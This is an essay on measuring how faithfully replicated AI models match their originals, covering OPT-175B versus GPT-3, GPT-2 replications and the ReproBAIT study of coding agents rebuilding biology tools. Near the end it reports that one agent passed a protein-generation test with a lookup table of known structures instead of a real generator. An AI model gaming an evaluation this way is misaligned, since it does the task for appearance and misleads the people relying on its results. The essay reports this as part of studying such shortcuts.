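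When researchers can measure loss, it varies little between training runs. *onóna* (2026) describes two models of 142 million parameters, trained from different seeds, that finished with losses of 2.8777 and 2.8693, a difference of 0.008. Two models of 330 million parameters, trained with different arrangements of graphics processors, finished 0.001 apart. These are only two pairs of small models, but they suggest that a gap of several hundredths between a replica and its original would be more than run-to-run variation.

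Similar losses do not guarantee similar abilities. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced HELM, tested 30 models and found that bits per byte on the Pile was a poor predictor of accuracy on other tasks. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B were among the five best models at predicting text, yet every model that clearly won more than half of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy had at least 50 billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained both of its models on the Pile, which gave them an advantage at predicting similar text. A replica can have a lower loss than its original for the same reason, and that difference counts against its fidelity.

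### OPT-175B's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks with OpenAI's prompts and, as far as they could reconstruct it, OpenAI's method. They compared the results with OpenAI's published GPT-3 scores. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks. It did worse on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science exam questions, and on MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions that can have several correct answers. On three others (CB, BoolQ and WSC), scores in both model families varied unpredictably with model size. On the remaining task, WiC, the OPT models always scored higher.

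The OPT paper gives the individual scores only as points on graphs. *OPT-IML* (2022), a later paper on fine-tuned OPT models, lists OPT-175B's scores on 14 of the 16 tasks. The table compares 12 of these scores with GPT-3's published ones. It leaves out MultiRC and WiC, which the OPT paper also left out of its averages.

| Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | OPT, zero-shot | Difference | GPT-3, few-shot | OPT, few-shot | Difference |
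|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 83.2 | 82.9 | −0.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 | −0.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 79.5 | −1.5 | 82.3 | 81.6 | −0.7 |
| ARC Easy (science exams) | 68.8 | 67.0 | −1.8 | 70.1 | 76.8 | +6.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science exams) | 51.4 | 44.1 | −7.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 | −1.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 58.4 | +0.8 | 65.4 | 64.5 | −0.9 |
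| Winograd (pronouns) | 88.3 | 85.3 | −3.0 | 88.6 | 87.8 | −0.8 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | 73.7 | +3.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 60.1 | −0.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 | −0.7 |
| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 46.4 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 70.0 | −12.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 91.0 | 87.0 | −4.0 | 92.0 | 91.4 | −0.6 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 63.5 | 60.3 | −3.2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | −1.9 |
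| WSC (pronouns) | 65.4 | 51.4 | −14.0 | 75.0 | 75.1 | +0.1 |
| Average | 68.9 | 66.3 | −2.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 | −1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues say in a graph caption that OPT trails GPT-3 when the prompt includes examples, but in the text they call the two models' averages similar. In their table, OPT-175B's few-shot average is 1.1 points lower, but the difference is less than 0.1 points without the CB benchmark. CB has only 56 questions, and GPT-3 answered about seven more of them correctly than OPT-175B did.

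The few-shot prompts also differed. OpenAI used 7 to 100 examples, depending on the task, while Meta used 32, or as many as would fit, for every task.

### MultiRC and WiC

Zhang and colleagues left these two tasks out of the averages because each seemed to favor one model family. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing should score about 50%. OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-3 without examples, while OPT-175B scored 56.6%. The scoring method most likely failed to register GPT-3's answers, because a model could get every yes-or-no question wrong only by reliably distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

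On MultiRC, the published zero-shot scores are 27.6% for GPT-3 and 7.5% for OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same test on Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold through its API, and could not reproduce GPT-3's published score. They concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently.

Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI reports identical MultiRC scores for zero-shot and one-shot testing at all eight model sizes, which is very unlikely unless someone entered one set of results twice. Such a mistake would not explain the few-shot gap, where GPT-3 scores 32.5% and OPT-175B scores 14.0%.

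If running a test on the original model does not reproduce its published score, a replica's low score on that test is no evidence of a bad copy. The 20-point gap on MultiRC therefore reveals almost nothing about how closely OPT-175B matches GPT-3. The failure to reproduce GPT-3's published score also makes the matches on other tasks less convincing. If Meta's method added three points on some task, a replica that was three points worse would appear to match GPT-3 on it. Zhang and colleagues mention checking the published scores against the API only for MultiRC.

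Leaving out both tasks was reasonable, but including them would move OPT-175B's zero-shot average from 2.6 points below GPT-3's to 0.4 points above it, entirely because GPT-3 scored zero on WiC.

### How the test setup changes a score

The largest differences on ARC may also come from the scoring. Some answers are probable after almost any question because they use common words, so picking the most probable answer can mislead. For ARC, OpenAI corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question:

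P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

*OPT-IML* describes choosing the answer with the highest likelihood, as in the original OPT tests, and does not mention this correction. OPT-175B does much worse than GPT-3 on ARC Challenge when given no examples, and much better on ARC Easy when given some. The difference in scoring rules could explain at least part of both results.

Prompt wording matters even more. The OPT prompts came from those used for GPT-3, which OpenAI had refined to get good results. *OPT-IML* also tested OPT-175B with two other prompt collections, PromptSource and FLAN, and averaged the scores over several prompts for each task. All the scores below are zero-shot and come from the same weights.

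| Task | Prompts based on GPT-3's | PromptSource | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 82.9 | 57.0 | Not tested |
| Winogrande | 73.7 | 50.1 | 57.7 |
| ARC Easy | 67.0 | Not tested | 39.4 |
| CB | 46.4 | 38.9 | 8.9 |
| WSC | 51.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 |
| BoolQ | 60.1 | Not tested | 62.1 |

OPT-175B's score on Winogrande drops by over 20 points with PromptSource's wording, while its score on BoolQ rises by two with FLAN's. Comparing OPT-175B with GPT-3 on GPT-3's own prompts is fair in the sense that both models get the same questions, but it doesn't show whether they would respond alike to the less polished prompts most users write.

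The answer format can have a larger effect than the wording. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the best of four endings to a passage. Liang and colleagues got 79.1% from OPT-175B when they presented each ending in a separate prompt and compared the probabilities. When they listed all four endings in one prompt and gave five worked examples, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3's published zero-shot score is 78.9%, so OPT-175B matches it with the first format and falls about 49 points short with the second.

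GPT-3 has at least two published scores on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. The Chinchilla paper gives it 43.9% with five examples, while *OPT-IML* lists 32.3% for OpenAI's Davinci and 34.2% for OPT-175B. OPT-175B is therefore either nearly 10 points worse than GPT-3 or about two points better, depending on which GPT-3 score is used.

A public dispute arose in 2023 over LLaMA's score on the same test, MMLU. Meta had reported about 63% for the 65-billion-parameter model, but it scored about 49% on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The leaderboard's software compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer, while the original test compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. When testers used the letters, the model scored close to Meta's figure. Because Meta had shared the weights, outsiders could find the cause by running the model themselves.

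Mai and Liang (2024) wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways. Mai and Liang set up a leaderboard that tests every model with the same simple prompts and publishes all prompts and answers.

### Testing both models the same way

HELM had already taken that approach in 2022, with OPT-175B and Davinci among its 30 models. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the benchmark's 16 core tasks, and some well-known models had no test in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96% and, where they could, gave every model the same five-example prompts.

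HELM describes OPT-175B as one of the most accurate models overall. OPT-175B was also among the five best at predicting text from three collections, while Davinci was not. Davinci was among the three models that most often repeated long passages of copyrighted text word for word. Neither difference appears in OPT's 16-task comparison. *OPT-IML* reports scores of 63.2% for OPT-175B and 64.5% for Davinci on RAFT, a set of text-classification tasks that is also part of HELM.

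Testing two models with the same setup removes differences in method, but the setup can still favor one of them. Liang and colleagues found that the best format for multiple-choice questions varied from model to model, so whether a replica outscores its original could depend on the format.

Zhang and colleagues also compared OPT-175B with Davinci on harmful language. In one test, the models had to identify racist and sexist statements. The test used the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of the hateful statements and wrongly flags few others.

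| Prompt | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Several examples, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Several examples, yes, no or neither | 0.672 | 0.812 |

OPT-175B scores well above Davinci when the prompt includes several examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OPT-175B learned to recognize such language from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data. They also suspect that OpenAI had added safety controls to the API, which would mean Davinci was not exactly the GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper. Davinci's score of 0.354 is far below its score without examples, so that prompt may have suited it badly.

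The Reddit data may also have made OPT-175B more toxic. When the researchers had OPT-175B and Davinci continue 10,000 prompts, 25 times each, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often.

The tests for stereotypes gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar sentence without the stereotype. OPT-175B did so in 69.5% of pairs and GPT-3 in 67.2%. OPT-175B scored higher than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, the same on disability and lower on religion.

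On StereoSet, a similar test, OPT-175B showed slightly less stereotyping than Davinci, 59.9 against 60.8, where 50 means no preference. StereoSet also measures how often a model prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one, and there OPT-175B did worse, with 74.8 against 77.6. The test combines the two results:

combined score = sense score × (100 − stereotype score) / 50

This applies when the stereotype score is above 50, and gives 60.0 for OPT-175B and 60.8 for Davinci. The results are close because two differences partly cancel out.

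### When a two-point difference means something

Even a perfectly matched test gives an uncertain score, because its questions are only a sample of those the tester could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For two models tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The table is for two models that would each get 70% right in the long run. The last column gives the chance that their scores still differ by more than two points, the largest gap that Cottier's definition of a replication allows.

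| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap above two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 6.1 points | 8.7 points | 76% |
| WSC | 104 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 71% |
| RTE | 277 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 61% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 29% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 8% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

Two equally good models would exceed the two-point limit on CB about three times out of four. They would stay within it on CB, WSC and RTE together only about 3% of the time, so applying the limit to every benchmark in a set that includes these three would reject nearly all exact replications. The limit is reasonable for HellaSwag.

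Zhang and colleagues attribute the erratic results on CB, BoolQ and WSC to small test sets. That can explain the results on CB and WSC, but not on BoolQ, which has 3,270 questions. The 277 they report for BoolQ is the size of RTE. Their other explanation fits BoolQ better: both model families score about as well as a model that always gives the more common answer, so a tiny change in probabilities can change many answers at once.

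In practice, both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The precision then depends on d, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If their total scores are nearly equal, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With d at 20%, the standard error is 6.0 points for CB and 0.4 for HellaSwag. A researcher needs both models' answers to every question to calculate d, but developers usually publish only total scores.

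A small test can also make a bad copy look good. OPT-175B and GPT-3 have identical zero-shot scores on CB, but CB has only 56 questions, so their true abilities could easily differ by 10 points. Showing that two models are within two points of each other takes far more questions. If both score exactly 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference fits within two points either way only with about 4,000 questions, or about 1,900 if both models answer the same questions and exactly one of them is right on 20% of those.

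By these standards, OPT-175B's results are inconclusive. It is within two points of GPT-3 on 6 of the 12 tasks without examples in the prompt and on 10 with them. Its average differs from GPT-3's by 2.6 points without examples, which is outside the two-point limit, and by 1.1 points with them, which is inside it. Given the sizes of the 12 test sets, the standard error of the average difference is a little over one point, and most of the uncertainty comes from CB and WSC. The true gap without examples could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about five points. With examples, OPT-175B could be anywhere from three points worse than GPT-3 to one point better. Both ranges include gaps smaller and larger than two points.

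The two ARC differences noted above are 3.5 and 5.2 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but they could come from the scoring rule. The 2.3-point difference on CrowS-Pairs could easily be chance, since that test has only about 1,500 pairs.

### How much two runs of one recipe differ

Training results also vary by chance with the random seed. An outside replica is unlikely to be reliably closer to the original than a second training run by the original developer.

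Researchers have measured this mostly on small models. MultiBERTs is a set of 25 copies of BERT, each trained from a different seed. BERT is an earlier Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. For models of GPT-3's type, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there were 10 runs at each size.

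Accuracy was generally consistent between runs, but the individual answers were much less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It settled at about 0.5 for runs of the same model. On questions with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs chose the same answer only about 62% of the time. Larger models probably agree more often because they get more questions right. But two models can have the same score and still disagree on many questions, even when they share a recipe.

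Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Their losses jumped suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was unusual for their size. A team that repeated a recipe once could get such a run by chance. The original could also have been an outlier, in which case even an exact copy of the recipe would probably give a different result. With only one full run of each, nobody can check whether GPT-3 or Chinchilla was typical of its recipe.

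Larger experiments are rare because of their cost. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used 10 models of 7 billion parameters, each trained from a different seed on about 205 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, those 10 runs together took more than a quarter as much compute as training GPT-3.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a test that used less compute. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times, each time on different text. Average scores over 10 tasks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. An average over many tasks is therefore a better basis for a two-point limit than the score on any one task. Fully separate runs would probably differ more, since these three models shared most of their training.

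The usual error bars leave out variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as expected from the sampling of questions. If the same ratio held for pretraining, the standard error of a difference on HellaSwag would rise from 0.6 points to about 1.4, and a two-point gap would no longer be strong evidence of a real difference. Pretraining may behave differently from fine-tuning, so this only indicates how large the effect could be.

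Recent models that write out their reasoning can score differently on the same test even when their weights haven't changed, because the software picks tokens partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between attempts. On the smaller tests, a single question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the average of 20 attempts still has a standard error of 2.2 points. The tests that compare answer probabilities, including the OPT tasks in the table, do not have this problem.

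### What a careful comparison would include

Replicators should test the original and the replica with the same software, prompts and scoring rule, while the developer still offers access to the original. They should rely on the original's published scores only if they cannot test it themselves, as with Chinchilla. In that case, they should first test an openly available model that the developer also tested. If they cannot reproduce the developer's score for that model, their score for the replica will not be comparable with the published ones either.

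The comparison should also use several prompts and answer formats, chosen before anyone sees the results, because one format can favor either model. The tests should have thousands of questions, and the replicators should publish both models' answers to every one. Readers could then calculate the uncertainty properly and check whether the models make the same mistakes, since a completely different kind of system can get the same total score.

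If the original model's probabilities are available, the comparison should include bits per byte on several kinds of text written after both models' training cutoffs, so that neither was trained on it. The comparison should also include behavior that the replica's makers had no reason to tune, such as how often the model produces toxic text.

Finally, the replicators should run their own training recipe at least twice, on a smaller model if they cannot afford a second full run. If the replica differs from the original about as much as the two runs differ from each other, it is as close as anyone could expect. If it differs several times as much, something in the recipe is probably different, even if every score is within two points of the original's.

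## Replicas tested against an available original

Anyone comparing OPT-175B with GPT-3 has to rely on published scores and the outputs of OpenAI's API. GPT-2 allows a better test because OpenAI eventually released its weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but OpenAI withheld the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version for most of that year, and outsiders built their own versions in the meantime. Anyone can now run the original and a replica side by side and check whether two models that match on one test also match on others.

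### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2019. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the project took about 200 hours of work and cost €600 to €800. Google provided the expensive part, a cluster of its TPU processors, for free. Leahy considered the cluster more powerful than OpenAI's. The final run took about a week.

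OpenAI had published neither its training code nor its text, so Leahy had to find substitutes:

- OpenAI's optimizer, Adam, stores two extra numbers for every parameter and did not fit in the processors' memory. Leahy used a more economical one called Adafactor.
- Leahy collected web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had, but the links were newer, and only one of OpenAI's two text-extraction programs processed them.
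- Leahy's software chose only texts of at least 512 tokens 70% of the time. The GPT-2 paper describes no such preference.
- Leahy was unsure of OpenAI's learning-rate schedule and of how it used dropout, which means randomly switching off part of the network during training.

These differences turned out to matter a great deal, though Leahy had called them minor. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that the scores and samples published with the model were unreliable. The evaluation code had errors, some of the test text had leaked into the training text, and the sample passages came from a copy of the model saved about halfway through training. With OpenAI's help, Leahy then obtained figures comparable with GPT-2's. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better, and the last column converts the gap in perplexity into a difference in loss.

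| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 0.85 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 2.54 |
| Penn Tree Bank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 1.71 |

Two training runs of the same small model can differ by less than a hundredth in final loss, so these gaps are very large. On LAMBADA, the replica typically gave the correct word about one thirteenth of the probability that GPT-2 gave it. Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and copied most of the published design, but doubted that the replica wrote text as well as OpenAI's 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

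Leahy had also trained a replica of that 117-million-parameter model, whose weights OpenAI had already released, and described it as a weaker version. This was a warning, because a poor copy at a size where the original is public gives good reason to expect a poor copy at a larger size. Looking for the fault in the smaller model also takes much less compute. Leahy blamed the training setup and hyperparameters and believed the problems were easy to fix, but chose not to continue.

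A team at Brown University did better later in 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a replication by two master's students with no previous language modeling experience. They started from the code for Grover, a model that other researchers had built to generate fake news and help detect it. They changed Grover's training objective to match GPT-2's and left its hyperparameters almost unchanged. They valued the computing at about $50,000.

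For the training text, the Brown team followed OpenAI's description of WebText and collected pages that Reddit users had upvoted. They kept only pages in English, removed near-duplicates, and left out Wikipedia because several benchmarks draw on it. They also dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens as likely low quality. After they had finished, OpenAI released 260,000 documents from WebText. These ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens, so the team had excluded short pages of a kind that GPT-2 had trained on and included pages longer than any in OpenAI's sample.

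Despite these differences, Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of their test sets. They tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI's researchers about the model and its evaluation, so they could not be sure they had run the tests in the same way.

Both projects used text from pages linked on Reddit, and neither team had access to OpenAI's dataset. The Brown team reused training code and settings that had already produced a good model, while Leahy assembled a setup from the paper. This fits Leahy's own explanation and suggests that working code can help a replicator more than a closer match to the original data. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two projects also differed in optimizer, text cleaning and much else.

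### Lower loss and worse answers

Perplexity does not show how a replica will behave after further training. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Giles Thomas (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-2 small.

Thomas's replicas follow the design of GPT-2 small with one deliberate change. GPT-2 uses a single table of numbers both to read tokens in and to score the possible next tokens, while the replicas use a separate table for each task. The second table raises the number of parameters from 124 million to 163 million and lowers the loss. Most of the replicas trained on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, or 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio given by the Chinchilla law.

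Thomas tests every model's loss on 19.7 million tokens of FineWeb held back from training, and how well it follows instructions. For the second test, Thomas fine-tunes each model on part of Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, until its loss on a separate part of Alpaca starts to rise. The model then responds to instructions it has not seen, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores the responses out of 100. GPT-5.5 receives all the models' responses to an instruction at once, to keep the scoring consistent.

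*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (2026), an earlier post by Thomas, describes a replica that trained for 37 hours and reached a lower loss than GPT-2 small but did worse at following instructions. The table includes this replica, in the fourth row, and some later replicas. All the instruction scores come from one marking session. The table also includes GPT-2 medium, which is more than twice the size of GPT-2 small, for comparison.

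| Model | Test loss | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 42.9 |
| Replica, 6.4 billion tokens | 3.325 | 18.8 |
| Replica, 3.2 billion tokens, used twice | 3.326 | 18.5 |
| Replica, 3.2 billion tokens | 3.419 | 17.5 |
| Replica with the best instruction score | 3.420 | 20.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 25.7 |
| Replica trained on educational pages | 4.167 | 17.6 |

The replica in the second row has a loss about two thirds of the way from GPT-2 small's to GPT-2 medium's. Its instruction score is 19, which is 7 points below GPT-2 small's. The score would be about 37 if instruction scores rose in proportion to the fall in loss.

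This is partly because the loss test favors the replicas, which were trained on FineWeb, while GPT-2 was not. Testing on the Pile favored EleutherAI's models in a similar way. GPT-2 small also has fewer parameters. Thomas compares GPT-2 small to a runner who finishes close behind the leaders on a course where all the others train, and who is therefore probably the best runner in the race.

### The explanations Thomas tested

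Thomas first suspected that the length of fine-tuning explained GPT-2 small's lead. GPT-2 small had stopped after two passes through the Alpaca examples, while the replicas took up to seven. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (2026), Thomas gave every model four passes, then seven. After four passes, GPT-2 small scored 25.7 and the best replica scored 15.1. After seven, the scores were 24.9 and 16.9. GPT-2 small's lead was larger when every model had the same number of passes, so the length of fine-tuning does not explain it.

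The test software also had a bug. It was meant to restore the weights from before the loss started rising, but it had saved only a pointer to the current weights, so it always tested the model after one pass too many. Thomas fixed this and made the software use all the validation examples instead of the first few. After both changes, one replica rose from eleventh place to third. GPT-2 small stayed second, behind GPT-2 medium, with 26.1 points to the best replica's 20.7.

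Thomas's results give no support to the idea that dropout during pretraining made GPT-2 more adaptable, though they come from only one pair of runs. Thomas had trained one replica with dropout and a matching one without it. After the bug fix, the replica with dropout scored 17.0 and the other 20.7. Thomas has since turned to the effect of dropout during fine-tuning.

Thomas considered the most plausible explanation to be that GPT-2 had trained for much longer. WebText contained 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens, four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of GPT-2 small's size. OpenAI may also have trained on it many times. Thomas calculated about 42 passes from another replicator's report, but calls the inputs shaky.

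Thomas therefore trained two replicas for twice as long, one on new text and one on the same text again. Thomas had recorded a 70% chance beforehand that both would follow instructions better than the earlier replicas. Loss fell by about 0.09 for both, but their instruction scores rose by only about one point. When GPT-5.5 marked the same answers again, the gains were 0.2 and 1.2 points. Its scores typically move by a point or two between markings of the same answers, so there may have been no improvement at all. The experiment doesn't rule out too little training as the explanation, because if the estimate of 42 passes is right, GPT-2 small was trained on about 420 billion tokens, and Thomas's longest run covered about 1.5% of that.

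The remaining possible explanation is the training text. Two of Thomas's replicas trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the more educational pages in FineWeb. They have the highest losses, yet they follow instructions better than most of the others. In the corrected results, the correlation between loss and instruction score is −0.69 for the 12 replicas trained on ordinary FineWeb, so a lower loss tends to go with better answers. Adding the two FineWeb-Edu replicas weakens the correlation to −0.18. Loss seems to be a fair guide only among models trained on the same text, and GPT-2 was trained on different text from the replicas. A replicator cannot use the original WebText, but a natural next test would be to train a replica on the Brown team's public imitation of it. More educational text is not a complete answer, since the FineWeb-Edu replica that trained for twice as long scored no better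 than the other.

Chance also has a large effect on these scores. Thomas trained two pairs of models, using the same data and settings within each pair but different numbers of graphics processors. In the tests before the bug fix, one pair had similar losses, 3.54 and 3.58, but instruction scores of 18.7 and 11.9. The other pair's scores differed by 3.7 points, with the opposite hardware setup scoring higher. After the fix, the differences shrank to 3.9 and 1.3 points.

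Repeating the fine-tuning can also change the result. In the first round of Thomas's tests, GPT-2 small beat the best replica by 0.4 points. When Thomas repeated the fine-tuning, the lead was 4.2 points. The size of GPT-2 small's advantage is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. GPT-2 small scored higher than every replica in every round, and its corrected score is about three standard deviations above the average of the 14 replicas.

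Thomas's working theory is that pretraining can reach equally low losses with very different weights, some of which are much better starting points for fine-tuning. GPT-2's early stop after two passes fits this theory, because a model that starts closer to a good solution should need less training to reach it. But the theory mostly restates the problem, since it does not explain why OpenAI's weights are a better starting point.

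### Fidelity as a percentage

By loss, Thomas's replica in the fourth row is slightly better than GPT-2 small, and by instruction score it is about two thirds as good. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, use a measure that expresses such comparisons as a single number:

reproduction fidelity = 100 × replica's score / original's score

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild AI tools for biology from a published description. For each attempt, an agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access, and could use any design. Four agents each tried to rebuild three tools, making three attempts per tool with the abstract and three with the full text,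 for 72 attempts in all.

ProteinMPNN proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. Its score is the percentage of positions where the proposal matches the natural protein. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes. For its score, ProteinMPNN designs a chain for each shape, a program called ESMFold predicts how the chain would fold, and the shape passes if the predicted fold is within 1.5 ångströms of the original shape. The third tool, which the researchers do not name, is closed-source and generates drug-like molecules. Its score is the percentage of outputs that are chemically valid.

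The table gives the range of the agents' average fidelities. The RFdiffusion3 range excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not build a working generator.

| | Molecule generator | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's score | 97.5% | 50.9% | 95% |
| Highest possible fidelity | 103% | 196% | 105% |
| Fidelity from the abstract | 101–102% | 68–101% | 0–20% |
| Fidelity from the full paper | 99–101% | 77–110% | 0–23% |
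| Average cost per attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

The percentages mean different things for different tools. The molecule generator's replicas scored close to 100%, but a program that returned one valid molecule 100,000 times would score 103%, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues also checked for repetition and copying. In every attempt, at least 96.9% of the valid molecules were distinct, and at least 80.7% of those were absent from the training data. The replicas still differed in ways that the fidelity score doesn't capture. Two replicas with fidelities of 100.6% and 99.5% scored 0.05 and 1.97, respectively, on a measure of how far the generated molecules as a group depart from the training data.

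If fidelity is the replica's score divided by the original's, random guessing has 10% fidelity to ProteinMPNN, since it gets about 5% of positions right. By the same formula, a model that guessed on HellaSwag would be a 32% replica of GPT-3. Subtracting the score for guessing from both scores before dividing would make these percentages easier to interpret. Loss and perplexity are two ways of expressing the same result, but they give different fidelity figures. Because lower is better for both, fidelity could be calculated as the original's figure divided by the replica's, which would give Leahy's model 46% fidelity on LAMBADA by loss and 8% by perplexity.

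Measured fidelity also depends on which score is used for the original. The released ProteinMPNN scored 50.9% when the researchers ran it themselves, but its developers had published 52.4%. Using the published score would lower the best replica's fidelity from 112.5% to about 109%. For the molecule generator, the researchers had only the published score and could not check whether their own test would have reproduced it.

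ProteinMPNN is the most convincing success. The test proteins came from different structural families than the training proteins, so a replica could not do well by looking up close relatives. The replicas also did well on a second measure, perplexity, where lower is better. The released tool scored 4.05 on the test proteins, while replicas built from the full paper by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 3.34 to 3.70. The researchers attribute this lead to the agents optimizing more heavily for this particular score, and do not conclude that the replicas are better tools overall. No one made the proposed proteins in a laboratory to see whether they fold.

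A high fidelity score also does not show that the description was sufficient, because the agent may already know the original. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years. In 17 of the 24 attempts, an automated check found signs that the agent was recalling details it had not been given.

Low scores also need a baseline. The researchers ran the original developers' training code for 12 hours on the same hardware, and it reached 89% fidelity for ProteinMPNN and 0% for RFdiffusion3. An agent that scores 0% on RFdiffusion3 has therefore done no worse than the original code did with the same compute, at least when that code uses its published settings.

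### High scores from the wrong kind of tool

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% fidelity on RFdiffusion3, far above the other agents. In all six attempts, it built a lookup table that returned known protein structures. Between 86% and 98% of its outputs were nearly identical to entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Real proteins usually pass the folding test, so the table scored well without generating anything new. The low cost and short running time were clues. These attempts averaged $4.58 and used about an hour and a half of GPU time, while Claude Opus 5's averaged $54.28 and used nearly the full 12 hours.

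Claude Opus 5 did train generators, and its best two attempts reached 57.9% and 60.0%. But their outputs were almost entirely made of helices, one of the two common structures in proteins. The other is the beta-sheet, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. The released tool produced sheets in 98 of its 100 shapes, while each of Opus's two attempts produced them in at most one of 100. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that shapes made only of helices may pass the folding test more easily, in which case even 60% overstates the quality of Opus's generator.

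| | Released RFdiffusion3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest-scoring attempt from the abstract | Claude Opus 5, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 100% | 105% | 60% |
| Near-copies of known structures | Not reported | 86% | 0% |
| Share of structure in helices | 51% | 45% | 98% |
| Share of structure in strands | 40% | 41% | 0.4% |

No single extra check would have caught both problems. The lookup table has almost the same balance of helices and strands as the original, so it would have looked like an excellent replica in a comparison of structures. Opus's generator copies nothing, so a search for near-copies would not have flagged it. The researchers had given the agents software to compute the main score for their own designs, but the agents' instructions and that score could not rule out every shortcut. Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted none of the attempts as a clear reproduction of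 RFdiffusion3, even in the limited form they tested.

### What different uses require

A replica can match its original's scores, behavior on new tasks, or way of producing outputs. Which of these it needs to match depends on its intended use.

Matching a score is enough for someone who wants to know what it costs to reach a given level of performance. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), uses GPT-2 as such a target. For about $73, his training code now produces a model that beats GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations. The comparison is useful even if the new model resembles GPT-2 in no other way. A score can also be enough for a narrow job if the test resembles the job and cannot be passed with shortcuts. For example, a laboratory that needs amino acid chains for given protein shapes could reasonably start with a ProteinMPNN replica that did well on unfamiliar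 protein families.

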